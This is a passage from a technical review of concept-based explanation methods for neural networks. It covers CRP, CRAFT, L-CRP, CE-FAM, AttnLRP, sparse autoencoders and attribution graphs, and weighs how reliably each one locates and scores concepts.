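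The results can also change from one run to the next. DRSA's objective has many local optima, so Chormai and colleagues start from three random rotations and keep the best result. NMF can have several solutions with zero error. The activations $(4,7)$ are one part wheels and two parts windows, but they are also $4 \cdot (1,0) + 7 \cdot (0,1)$, which uses the original channels as concepts. Both use only non-negative numbers and reconstruct the activations exactly, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer wheels and windows.

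### Comparing learned concepts with labelled ones

If reconstruction can't identify the right concepts, human labels might. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, compare two kinds of method. A concept bottleneck model uses labelled examples to learn directions for named concepts, then predicts the class from those concepts. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to perform dictionary learning with mostly zero weights, needs no labels. Both end up with a set of directions $d_i$ and non-negative weights, so both define a concept cone, the set of all vectors they can build by adding their directions together:

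$$\mathcal{C}_D = \Big\{ \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \; : \; \alpha_i \geq 0 \Big\}$$

Rocchi and colleagues don't expect the two sets of concepts to match one for one, since labels cover only what people thought to label. As a partial check, they propose that if the autoencoder has learned something meaningful, a few of its directions should combine to reproduce each labelled concept. Their coverage score measures how much of the labelled directions the autoencoder's cone can reproduce.

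Coverage failed Rocchi and colleagues' own sanity check. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a trained autoencoder had a coverage of 0.17, while one with random directions had 0.87. For DINOv2, a vision transformer, the scores were 0.01 and 0.87. Random directions score higher because they are spread out, while learned ones cluster where the activations are. In a plane, for example, three directions spaced evenly around a circle can reach any point by addition, but three close together reach only a narrow wedge. Rocchi and colleagues therefore advise against reading coverage alone. The failed check also weakens their finding that some types of autoencoder have "superior" coverage of about 0.73 on a dataset of birds, since random directions scored 0.65 with the same ResNet-50.

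The trained autoencoder did score better on the other measures. On ImageNet with the ResNet-50, a linear formula predicted 71% of the variance in the labelled concepts' activations from the trained autoencoder, compared with 32% from the random one. But when Rocchi and colleagues matched each learned concept to its closest labelled one and compared the most active concepts in each picture, the F1 score was only 0.14, against 0.04 for random directions. The learned concepts contained much of the same information as the labelled ones but divided it up differently, so a user looking for one named concept may have to combine many learned directions.

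## How accurately do these methods show where a concept is?

A concept may be a single channel or a direction across many channels. In either case, a map of it can show where a person would see the pattern in the picture, where the channel or direction responded, or where that response contributed to the output.

Suppose a photograph shows three wheels, one on a bicycle, one on a bus and one in deep shadow, and a wheel channel has activations of 4, 2 and 0 for them. When the network scores the class "bus", its later layers multiply the bicycle wheel's activation by 0 and the bus wheel's by 1.5, so the relevance scores are 0, 3 and 0. A map of presence marks all three wheels. A map of response shows the activations, so it marks the bicycle and bus wheels and is brightest on the bicycle wheel. A map of use shows the relevance scores, so it marks only the bus wheel. All three maps are correct,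 but a user who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Tracing a channel to the pixels

The simplest map of where a channel responds is its activation grid, enlarged to the size of the picture. If the grid is 14 by 14 and the picture is 224 pixels wide, each activation covers a block of 16 by 16 pixels, and smoothing between the blocks blurs the map. The cause of an activation may also lie outside its block, because the receptive field is usually much larger. The method doesn't work for fully connected layers, whose neurons have no position in a grid.

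In ConEx, Elisha and colleagues build concept maps from such grids. They add up the channels' grids, weighted by the concept's CAV, and remove negative values. They then divide by the highest value for the average of the concept's examples, which makes brightness comparable between pictures but doesn't make the map sharper.

CRP heatmaps that start from a channel's own activations trace its response back to individual pixels. Achtibat and colleagues used one to interpret a channel whose reference samples included a photograph of a field of flowers. It was hard to see what this photograph had in common with the others, but the heatmap showed that the channel was responding to some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. The other samples also contained red and orange objects.

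CRP heatmaps that start from a class score show where the network uses a channel to compute that score. How a channel is used can differ greatly from how it responds, as it did for the button channels. Both kinds of CRP map look more precise than an enlarged grid, but sharpness alone is not evidence of accuracy because the propagation rules affect where the relevance ends up.

### Tracing a learned direction

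CRAFT's concepts are directions, and tracing them to the pixels takes an extra step. For a picture with activations $a$ and concept vectors $V$, the concept weights are

$$u = \arg\min_{u \geq 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - uV^{\top}\rVert^2$$

A gradient-based heatmap for concept $j$ requires the derivative of $u_j$ with respect to the pixels, but $u$ comes from a numerical search, not a formula. Differentiating through every step of the search would be slow. The pseudo-inverse formula gives the best weights when negative ones are allowed, but CRAFT does not use those weights.

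Fel and colleagues solve this with implicit differentiation, which relies on conditions that hold at the solution. Let $\bar{u}$ contain one extra variable for each restriction $u_j \geq 0$. At the best weights,

$$(uV^{\top} - a)V - \bar{u} = 0, \qquad \bar{u} \odot u = 0$$

If $F$ stands for the left-hand sides, then $F = 0$ must still hold after a small change in $a$. This determines how the weights change:

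$$\frac{\partial (u, \bar{u})}{\partial a} = -\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial (u, \bar{u})}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}$$

The earlier example of wheels, $(2,1)$, and windows, $(1,3)$, shows the effect. With activations $(4,7)$, both weights are positive and the weight for wheels is $(3a_1 - a_2)/5 = 1$. Its derivatives are 0.6 for the first channel and −0.2 for the second. With activations $(1,4)$, the same formula gives −0.2, so CRAFT sets the weight to 0. A small change in the activations leaves it at 0, so the derivative is 0 and the map is blank. The pseudo-inverse would still give 0.6 and −0.2, so it would draw a map for a concept that CRAFT does not find in the picture.

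The chain rule carries the derivative from the activations to the pixels. CRAFT can use any attribution method to locate a concept, including those that hide parts of the picture and recompute the weights. The published examples use Grad-CAM, which weights each of a layer's activation grids by its average gradient and adds them up. The resulting maps are blurry because the grid is enlarged to the size of the picture.

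For an astronaut misclassified as a "shovel", CRAFT draws separate maps for the concepts "dirt" and "ski pants". Fel and colleagues suggest that the network confused the astronaut's trousers with ski pants because its training data probably contained no spacesuits. These are maps of response, since the "ski pants" map explains that concept's weight, not the "shovel" score. The concept's Sobol index covers the whole picture. If someone in real ski pants stood beside the astronaut, the map could therefore mark both people without showing which of them contributed more to "shovel".

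### Concept atlases

CRP can draw hundreds of maps for one picture, far too many for a person to compare, so Achtibat and colleagues combine them into a concept atlas. They divide the picture into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and add up each channel's relevance within each patch. The atlas colours each patch by its most relevant channel and adds dots in the colour of the second most relevant.

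For the northern flicker, the atlas shows "red spot" and "black eyes" on the head and two channels for dots over most of the upper body. It also shows "red spot" as the second most relevant channel in part of the tail, where the network had used an easily missed stripe of red. For a green anole lizard, one of the most relevant channels responds to grainy texture on both the animal's scales and the stone wall, which an outline of the lizard would separate.

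An atlas shows how channels rank by relevance, but not how much relevance each has. A top-ranked channel gets the same solid colour whether it has 6% or 60% of a patch's relevance. Patch boundaries, like those of ACE's segments, don't depend on what the network recognises, so they can cut through a single pattern. Achtibat and colleagues also describe a version that avoids this by colouring individual pixels.

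### Why a correct map can miss the object

Like a heatmap that highlights the grass around a dog, a concept map that falls outside the named object may be correct. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrate this with a map that is exact by construction. They divide the score of the linear classifier behind a CAV, $v \cdot z + b$, among the layer's $H \times W$ positions:

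$$\phi^*_{h,w} = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_c v_{c,h,w}\, z_{c,h,w}$$

These values add up to the classifier's score, so the map shows exactly how much each position contributed. It often highlighted wheels and stretches of road for "car", and the upper corners of the picture for "building". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suspect that the classifier used sky in those corners as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. But a sky detector should mark the whole sky. They think the corners stand out because convolutional layers pad the edges of their input, which gives the network information about absolute position.

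The map is exact only for the activations. An activation above the road may have a receptive field that includes the car's tyres, so the road itself may not be the cause. But a second experiment supports the view that these classifiers rely on a concept's surroundings. For each of 148 concepts, the researchers collected pictures that the classifier had wrongly labelled as containing the concept, such as street scenes without cars. They then trained a new classifier to distinguish those pictures from others, without using any examples of the concept. On a balanced test of the real concept, the new classifiers averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the originals. The average cosine similarity between the new and original CAVs was 0.62.

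### One object at a time

A picture with several objects needs a separate map for each object. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, by Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues, adapts CRP to networks that locate objects. This version, L-CRP, differs from CRP only in where the backward pass starts.

An object detector draws boxes and scores each box for every class, so L-CRP starts from one class score of one box. A segmentation network scores every class at every pixel. To explain class $y$, L-CRP starts with

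$$R_{(p,q,c)} = \begin{cases} f_{(p,q,c)} & \text{if } c = y \text{ and } y \text{ has the highest score at } (p,q) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The user can narrow this further, for example to the pixels of a bus's wheels. Ordinary heatmaps are not very informative for networks that output a box or outline, because they tend to resemble that output. The separate maps can show more. For example, when one network outlined a horse, the map for a vertical-bar channel showed relevance on the hurdle beside it.

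Dreyer and colleagues measure reliance on background with a context score. The score is the share of a channel's positive relevance that falls outside the object's box or outline, averaged over several pictures. A box also contains some background, so a score based on boxes can miss reliance on background right next to the object.

To check the context scores, they replaced the backgrounds with noise or plain colours, at full or half strength, and measured how much each channel's relevance changed. If a channel relies on the background, its relevance should change a lot. The table compares this change with the context scores from different kinds of map, for two segmentation networks and two object detectors. The error is the typical difference between the two measures, in percentage points.

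| Map used for the context score | Correlation with measured change | Error across the four networks |
|---|---|---|
| L-CRP, traced to pixels | 69.4% | 15.7–19.8 |
| LRP relevance, on the channel's grid | 66.8% | 16.9–21.9 |
| Activation grid | 65.1% | 35.5–47.6 |
| Grad-CAM | 24.7% | 23.1–27.8 |

Activation grids correlate almost as well as L-CRP but greatly overestimate how much the network uses the background. This is because, for example, a channel for giraffe skin responds to every giraffe in the picture, so when the user asks about one giraffe, the others count as background. Using relevance mostly avoids this error, even on the coarse grid, and tracing relevance to the pixels gives a smaller further improvement. The test somewhat favours L-CRP, because Dreyer and colleagues used its scores to choose the channels and pictures and measured changes in relevance instead of in the network's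 output.

The researchers tested the output directly in a few cases. The detector YOLOv6 appeared to use dog features to recognise frisbees. When they painted the dog out of one picture, the network no longer detected the frisbee. Setting the dog channels to zero lowered the frisbee's logit by about 6% in pictures with a dog and had no significant effect in pictures without one. The small drop suggests that these channels accounted for only part of the dog's effect, or that the detection was already close to failing.

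Removing "person" channels also affected surfboards more than removing "surfboard" channels affected people. In the training data, 97% of surfboards appeared with a person, but only 5% of people appeared with a surfboard, so the absence of a person was much stronger evidence against a surfboard than the absence of a surfboard was against a person.

### Scoring maps against human outlines

Other researchers score concept maps against outlines that people have drawn. The usual score is intersection over union, the number of pixels in both the map and the outlined area divided by the number in at least one of them. A map has no sharp edge, so the score depends on how many of its brightest pixels researchers keep. It also depends on the object's size. Keeping a random half of the picture's pixels gives a score of 0.33 for an object that fills half the picture, but only 0.05 for one that fills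 a twentieth.

Kuroki and Yamasaki (2025), in *CE-FAM*, correct for both. They calculate the overlap at many thresholds, take the area under the resulting curve, and compare it with the areas for a random map and an ideal one:

$$\text{NRA} = \frac{\text{AUC} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{ideal}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

This normalised region accuracy (NRA) is 0 for a random map and 1 for a perfect one, whatever the object's size.

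The CE-FAM method locates concepts by name without labelled examples. It averages each channel's activations in several layers of the classifier and trains a small branch network to predict CLIP's vector for the same picture from these averages. The score for a concept such as "hair" is the similarity between the predicted vector and CLIP's vector for the text. CE-FAM then makes a map as Grad-CAM does, but with the gradients of the concept score instead of the class score. It picks the layer where masking the most important channels lowers the concept score most. It measures the concept's contribution to the prediction by masking the same channels and tracking the class probability.

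Kuroki and Yamasaki compared CE-FAM with CLIP-Dissect and WWW, two earlier methods that use CLIP to match each concept to individual channels. The table gives the average NRA for a ResNet-50 on Broden, a collection of images in which concepts are outlined.

| Type of concept | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.327 | 0.322 | 0.459 |
| Parts | 0.265 | 0.230 | 0.316 |
| Materials | 0.350 | 0.265 | 0.375 |
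| Colours | 0.393 | 0.296 | 0.294 |

CE-FAM did best except on colours, for which a single channel may be enough. But these figures overstate the accuracy of all three methods, because the researchers took each method's four leading candidates and kept the map that best fitted the outline, which a user without an outline cannot do. With only the first candidate, CE-FAM's average fell from 0.361 to 0.239, and only 15% of its maps had an NRA above 0.5, compared with 10.5% for CLIP-Dissect and 5% for WWW. CE-FAM did better on whole objects, with 74% of its maps above 0.5 on ImageNet pictures when the concepts were the class names.

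Large regions are also easier for other methods to locate. *ConceptScope* (2025) uses the activations of a sparse autoencoder to roughly outline concepts, and tests these outlines on 2,000 pictures from ADE20K. Their area under the precision-recall curve was 0.399, compared with 0.302 for attention maps from LLaVA-NeXT, a model that processes pictures and text. The outlines were most accurate for large areas such as lakes.

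### Agreement with people

These scores measure how closely a map matches a person's judgment of where something is. They are a fair test of maps that show where a concept is present, but they don't test faithfulness to the classifier, because a program that outlined every object without using the classifier could get a perfect score.

A common measure, the energy-based pointing game, is the share of a map's total brightness that falls inside the outline, with higher scores counted as better. For a map without negative values, it equals one minus L-CRP's context score. If 30% of a frisbee map's brightness lies on a dog, that 30% counts as an error in the map under the pointing game, but as a finding about the network under L-CRP. The score alone can't show which interpretation is right. A map with a single bright pixel also gets a perfect score if that pixel is inside the outline.

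Low overlap can therefore mean that the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the network uses something other than the named concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues can use overlap to judge whether the CAV represents the intended concept, because their map is exact for the classifier behind the CAV. For most other maps, nobody knows how large the map's own error is.

That error may be large. *CBM-Bench* (2026) ranked six concept bottleneck models by their pointing-game scores, using three attribution methods. On one dataset of object parts, the rankings from two of the methods had a correlation of 0.94, but those from another pair had a correlation of −0.37. Six models are too few for precise correlations, but a ranking that varies this much with the attribution method is weak evidence about the models. CE-FAM's scores also depend on the vision-language model it uses, as well as on the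 classifier. Replacing CLIP with a stronger model, SigLIP, raised the average NRA from 0.361 to 0.388 with the same ResNet-50.

The results also depend on the choice of score. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), the same kind of map scored lower for concepts than for whole classes on intersection over union (46% against 57%) but higher on average precision (88% against 83%).

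*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) reports how much each concept map overlaps with human outlines and, separately, how the concept's score changes as the highlighted parts of the input are removed or restored. The second measure tests the map against the model itself.

Kuroki and Yamasaki made a similar check on a picture of an indigo bunting (a blue bird) that the ResNet-50 had misclassified as a goldfinch. According to CE-FAM, "yellow" counted strongly against the correct class. When they masked the regions the map marked as yellow, the network classified the bird correctly.

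## Does the approach carry over to transformers and language models?

CRP depends on units people can recognise and on rules for passing relevance back through every layer. Transformers, the design behind most language models and many recent image classifiers, make both harder to achieve.

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or word fragments in a text and square patches in a picture. For each token it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to those numbers. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token separately.

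A transformer's residual stream has no channels in the earlier sense, because no filter slides across the input. Its individual coordinates may not mean anything either. Rotating the whole stream and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would change the coordinates but not the outputs. Inside an MLP, however, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation would change the output.

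### Rules for attention and normalisation

For each token, attention computes a score $x_i$ for every token $i$ that could supply information. The softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The output is the sum of the other tokens' value vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight. Normalisation layers then divide a token's activations by a measure of their overall size.

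LRP's basic rule applies to a sum of inputs multiplied by fixed weights. In attention, both the weights and the values depend on the input, and so does the divisor in normalisation. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) identified attention and normalisation as the places where conservation fails, and restored it by treating the attention weights and the divisors as constants. This makes both operations linear, but no relevance reaches the attention scores, so the explanation shows what information moved between tokens but not why.

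Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules that also cover the attention scores. Let $A_{ji}$ be the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$, $V_{ip}$ the value of token $i$ at coordinate $p$, and $O_{jp} = \sum_i A_{ji}V_{ip}$ the output. Each product $A_{ji}V_{ip}$ receives relevance in proportion to its contribution, then splits it equally between its two factors. The weight therefore receives

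$$R(A_{ji}) = \sum_p \frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp} + \varepsilon}\, R_{jp}$$

Suppose two tokens have weights of 0.75 and 0.25, both have a value of 4, and the output of 4 has relevance 4. The first token's weight and value receive 1.5 each, and the second token's receive 0.5 each.

For softmax, the rule is

$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Attention scores of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has relevance 1 and the second has none, the scores receive relevance of 0.24 and 0, and a hidden bias absorbs the other 0.76. The justification for the bias is that softmax gives equal, non-zero weights even when every score is zero, so part of its output doesn't come from the scores. The division is still somewhat arbitrary, because adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevance scores to 0.36 and −0.12.

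Normalisation has the simplest rule, which passes relevance through unchanged. A standard linear approximation would give nearly all the relevance to a bias instead of the inputs.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that AttnLRP is equivalent to multiplying each activation by its gradient, computed with a backward pass that has modified rules for products, normalisation and activation functions. It therefore takes about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) later extended the rules to any architecture built from elementary tensor operations by defining them for those operations. *Revisiting LRP* also extended the rules by adding relevance for positional encoding, the signal that represents each token's position, because ignoring it violated conservation.

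### How AttnLRP compares

Achtibat and colleagues tested the token scores by replacing tokens with a baseline value, first from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order. With a good method, the model's confidence falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The table gives the area between the two confidence curves (higher is better) for a vision transformer (ViT-B-16) and a language model (LLaMa 2-7b).

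| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Input × gradient | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention maps weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention weights | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

AttnLRP did best in all three tests. For the vision transformer, nearly all of its advantage over the older LRP came from using the γ-rule in the linear layers to suppress noise. With the same γ-rule, LRP with constant attention weights scored 6.06. Users still have to tune γ for vision transformers. The language model needed no γ-rule, so the improvement there came from AttnLRP's new rules.

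When Mixtral 8x7b, another language model, answered questions, the token AttnLRP scored highest was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for LRP with constant attention weights. The tokens highlighted by AtMan, which suppresses tokens inside the attention blocks, matched the full answers more closely, with an overlap of 0.83 compared with 0.72 for AttnLRP. Both are measures of plausibility, since a model may also use words outside the answer.

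Like LRP, AttnLRP scores every hidden neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used it on Phi-1.5, a small language model that predicts "Arctic" as the place where ice bears live. One highly relevant MLP neuron responded most strongly to sentences about cold weather. When the researchers switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model wrote that ice bears live in the "sweet, sugary treats of the candy store". Because they made both changes at once, the result shows that the sweets neuron can steer the model, but not that the prediction of "Arctic" depended on the cold-weather neuron.

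### Sparse autoencoders

Many MLP neurons are polysemantic, and the residual stream has no natural units at all. The usual remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which performs dictionary learning with far more directions than the activations have coordinates. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of mostly zero weights $f$, called a sparse code, and its decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

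$$f = g\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Each direction $d_i$, together with its weight $f_i$, is a feature. The function $g$ is often ReLU, and training then minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises large codes. TopK autoencoders enforce sparsity by keeping only the $k$ largest positive weights. One public set of these autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model, has 32,768 features per layer and keeps 16 for each token.

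The penalty helps with an ambiguity in the example of wheels, $(2,1)$, and windows, $(1,3)$. These directions and the original channels reconstruct the activations $(4,7)$ equally well, so reconstruction error alone can't distinguish them. If every direction has length one, the weights add up to 8.6 for wheels and windows and 11 for the channels, so the penalty favours wheels and windows. But a single feature in the direction of $(4,7)$ would need a weight of only 8.1, so an autoencoder with spare features could learn "one part wheels, two parts windows" as a separate concept.

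*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) examines twelve prompts that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". No single feature was active on all twelve, and larger dictionaries produced narrower features.

### Relevance for a learned feature

To score features, one writes the activations as the decoder's output plus whatever it missed, $e = x - \hat{x}$. Let $c$ be the gradient of the output with respect to $x$, either the ordinary one or the one modified by LRP's rules. Then

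$$x \cdot c = b_{\text{pre}} \cdot c + \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot c) + e \cdot c$$

and the relevance of feature $i$ is $f_i\,(d_i \cdot c)$, its activation times its gradient. Features now take the place of channels. Keeping one term of the sum and continuing the backward pass gives a concept-conditional heatmap, over words for a text and over pixels for a picture.

The decoder's reconstruction error also receives some of the relevance. Suppose the activations are $(4, 7.5)$, the decoder returns $(4,7)$ and the class weights are $(2,1)$. The score of 15.5 then consists of 5 for wheels, 10 for windows and 0.5 for the error, which doesn't correspond to a concept that anyone can name.

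In vision transformers, the patches keep their places in the picture, so a feature's activations still form a coarse map. But attention moves information between patches, so a feature can be active on one patch because of something in another. Features are also harder to name than in language models, where researchers can link them directly to words, as Rocchi and colleagues note. They add that small changes to an autoencoder's settings produce very different features with similar reconstruction error, and that even random dictionaries can do well on automatic tests of interpretability.

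### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". They wanted to know whether the model works out the state first or has memorised the answer.

They used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. Instead of rebuilding the activations it reads, it reads the residual stream at one layer and predicts the outputs of the MLPs from that layer onwards. This one had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active per token on average. With attention weights and normalisation divisors held constant, the effect of one feature on another is linear. The researchers could therefore draw an attribution graph, in which the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

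$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the derivative of $t$'s input with respect to $a_s$. This is again activation times gradient, but the target is a feature instead of the output.

To rank features, the method takes the absolute values of the edges and scales them so that those entering each node add up to 1. It then adds up the paths of every length:

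$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

If a "Texas" feature supplies 0.5 of the input to a "say Austin" feature, which supplies 0.6 of the input to the output, that path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the influence of "Texas". Removing features with little influence typically makes a graph ten times smaller but loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

Lindsey and colleagues then read texts that activate the remaining features and grouped similar features by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to activate "say Austin". The graph also has a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both reasoning and a shortcut.

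To check the graph, the researchers intervened in the original model. Pushing the "Dallas" features to negative values weakened "Texas" but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give an answer that wasn't a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and inserted "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is stronger evidence than the test with ice bears, because the graph predicted a specific new answer, which required the model to retrieve the inserted state's capital.

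It was also selected from the successful cases. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Ameisen and colleagues report that they usually try interventions at several layers and use the one with the largest effect.

### What the features leave out

Reconstruction errors are often large. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) measured the share of variance left unexplained by public SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model, and found that it ranged from 6% in the first layer to 53% in a late one. For cross-layer transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report errors of about 11.5% for a small 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the transcoder replaced all of the small model's MLPs, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only half of the test prompts.

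An attribution graph includes error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt. The graph's output then matches the model's exactly, but one can't trace an error node any further back. In a representative graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt. When a request to write malware used scrambled spelling, error nodes dominated at the prompt's tokens, and the researchers couldn't determine what triggered the model's refusal.

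Treating attention weights as constant leaves another gap. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question with "B", the graph shows that information came from option B, but not how the model identified B as correct. AttnLRP's rules do pass relevance into the attention scores, but they assign it to each token's features separately. Because an attention score depends on how well features of two tokens match, Ameisen and colleagues suggest scoring pairs of features instead, which greatly increases the number of scores.

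### Features that change between training runs

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting weights. When SAEs with 131,000 features were trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features recurred in another run. TopK SAEs were less stable than ReLU ones. Paulo and Belrose conclude that the features are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a list of the features the model truly uses.

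Different runs may find the same structure but divide it into features differently. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that groups of features span similar subspaces in different runs, even when the individual features don't match. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) compared attribution graphs across runs. Matching features one to one reproduced 22% of another run's graph, as a share of its squared size, while matching each feature with a combination of several reproduced 57%.

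For the part of the graph that involves only active features, the figure was 85% when the other run could use all its features, but 47% when it could use only its active ones. Most of the drop came from features that had just missed the cutoff for the top $k$. Two runs can therefore match on much of the computation and still produce different lists of important features.

### Explaining the substitute

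A transcoder can reproduce a model's activations without using the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible case with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". Transcoders trained separately on each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. A cross-layer transcoder merged these repeated steps, which made the graph easier to read but hid the interaction.

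They also applied the same disturbances to the original model and to the substitute. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graph's scores for how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablation. A graph is therefore a good source of hypotheses, but each important step still needs to be tested in the original model.

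Li's experiments with TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M show that a better description of the substitute can be a worse description of the model. An ordinary attribution graph assumes that the same features stay active after an intervention, but removing one feature changed which features were selected in the next layer 84% of the time. With a cutoff of 5, for example, a feature whose input rises from 4.9 to 5.1 jumps from 0 to 5.1. Li's "margin graph" predicts such jumps by selecting the top features again, which reduced the median error in the predicted features from 0.739 to 0.121.

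Li then put the predicted features back into the model and checked the effect on its choice between singular and plural verbs. The average error was 0.285 with the margin graph, 0.146 with the ordinary graph and 0.237 for a prediction of no change. The features do jump in the autoencoder, but the reconstruction error changes at the same time and largely cancels the jumps, so the model's own activations change much less. This is one task on one small model, but it shows that accurate predictions of features don't guarantee accurate predictions of behaviour.

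### Returning to neurons

One way to avoid both reconstruction error and unstable features is to use the model's own MLP neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the MLP's output, where a further layer of weights has already mixed the neurons' activations. On verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, explanations based on neurons were about 100 times smaller than those based on MLP outputs.

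The researchers scored neurons with RelP, a form of LRP that holds attention weights constant and halves the relevance at products. When they kept only about 200 neurons and replaced all the others with their average activations, the model's behaviour stayed almost the same. Using SAE features instead of neurons took about as few units. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, which did worse in almost every setting.

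The ranking of methods differs for larger units. In *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which scores whole attention heads and MLPs, integrated gradients beat AttnLRP on all ten tasks, though sometimes only slightly. On a set of multiple-choice science questions, the scores were 1.71 for a method that learns which components to keep, 1.12 for integrated gradients and 0.99 for AttnLRP.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas experiment on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. RelP selected 257 neurons, of which the researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into the same groups as the features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state. Changing the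 "state" group, however, did not alter the model's top answer.

Neurons leave no reconstruction error, but they can be harder to interpret. The story about Dallas is based on 23 of the 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete explanation still contains too many neurons for a person to read easily. In tests by Ameisen and colleagues, transcoder features were clearly more interpretable than neurons. Arora and colleagues reply that those tests selected neurons by how active they were, not by how much they contributed to the output.

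## Do the relevance scores reflect what the network computes?

In a CRP explanation, a channel's relevance score, heatmap and name can each be wrong independently. Suppose an explanation of a bee-eater photograph gives one channel 5% of the class score, highlights the bird and its perch, and labels the channel "animal on branch". The channel's real share might not be 5%. The perch might not have contributed to the channel's response. Or the channel might respond to any thin diagonal line, in which case the name would be wrong even if the share and heatmap were right.

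Most experiments test the relevance shares, because researchers can remove a channel and see how the output changes. Removing a channel can't test its name, since the output changes by the same amount whatever the channel is called. Testing a name requires new pictures, as in the tests Oikarinen and colleagues proposed. Some channels are also hard to name. In their published explanations for a lampshade, a koala and a grey catbird, Achtibat and colleagues could not clearly tell what several of the five most relevant channels represented. The heatmaps have been tested less than the shares, and the experiments with altered backgrounds mostly checked L-CRP's maps against relevance scores from the same method.

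### Removing channels in order

In an ablation test, the researcher ranks the channels of one layer by their relevance to a particular prediction. The researcher sets the most relevant channel to zero at every position, reruns the later layers and records the output, then sets the next channel to zero as well, and so on. If the ranking is good, the output should fall steeply at first.

Achtibat and colleagues ran this test on VGG-16 with 250 random ImageNet pictures, using only predictions with a probability above 50%. In a late layer with 512 channels, removing the 14 most relevant channels cut the network's confidence by 85% on average, removing 16 cut it by 90%, and removing 20 cut it by 95%. When they removed the least relevant channels first, confidence did not fall that far until only about four channels were left. Confidence fell more slowly in earlier layers, perhaps because many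 classes share simple features such as edges, and one such feature can often replace another.

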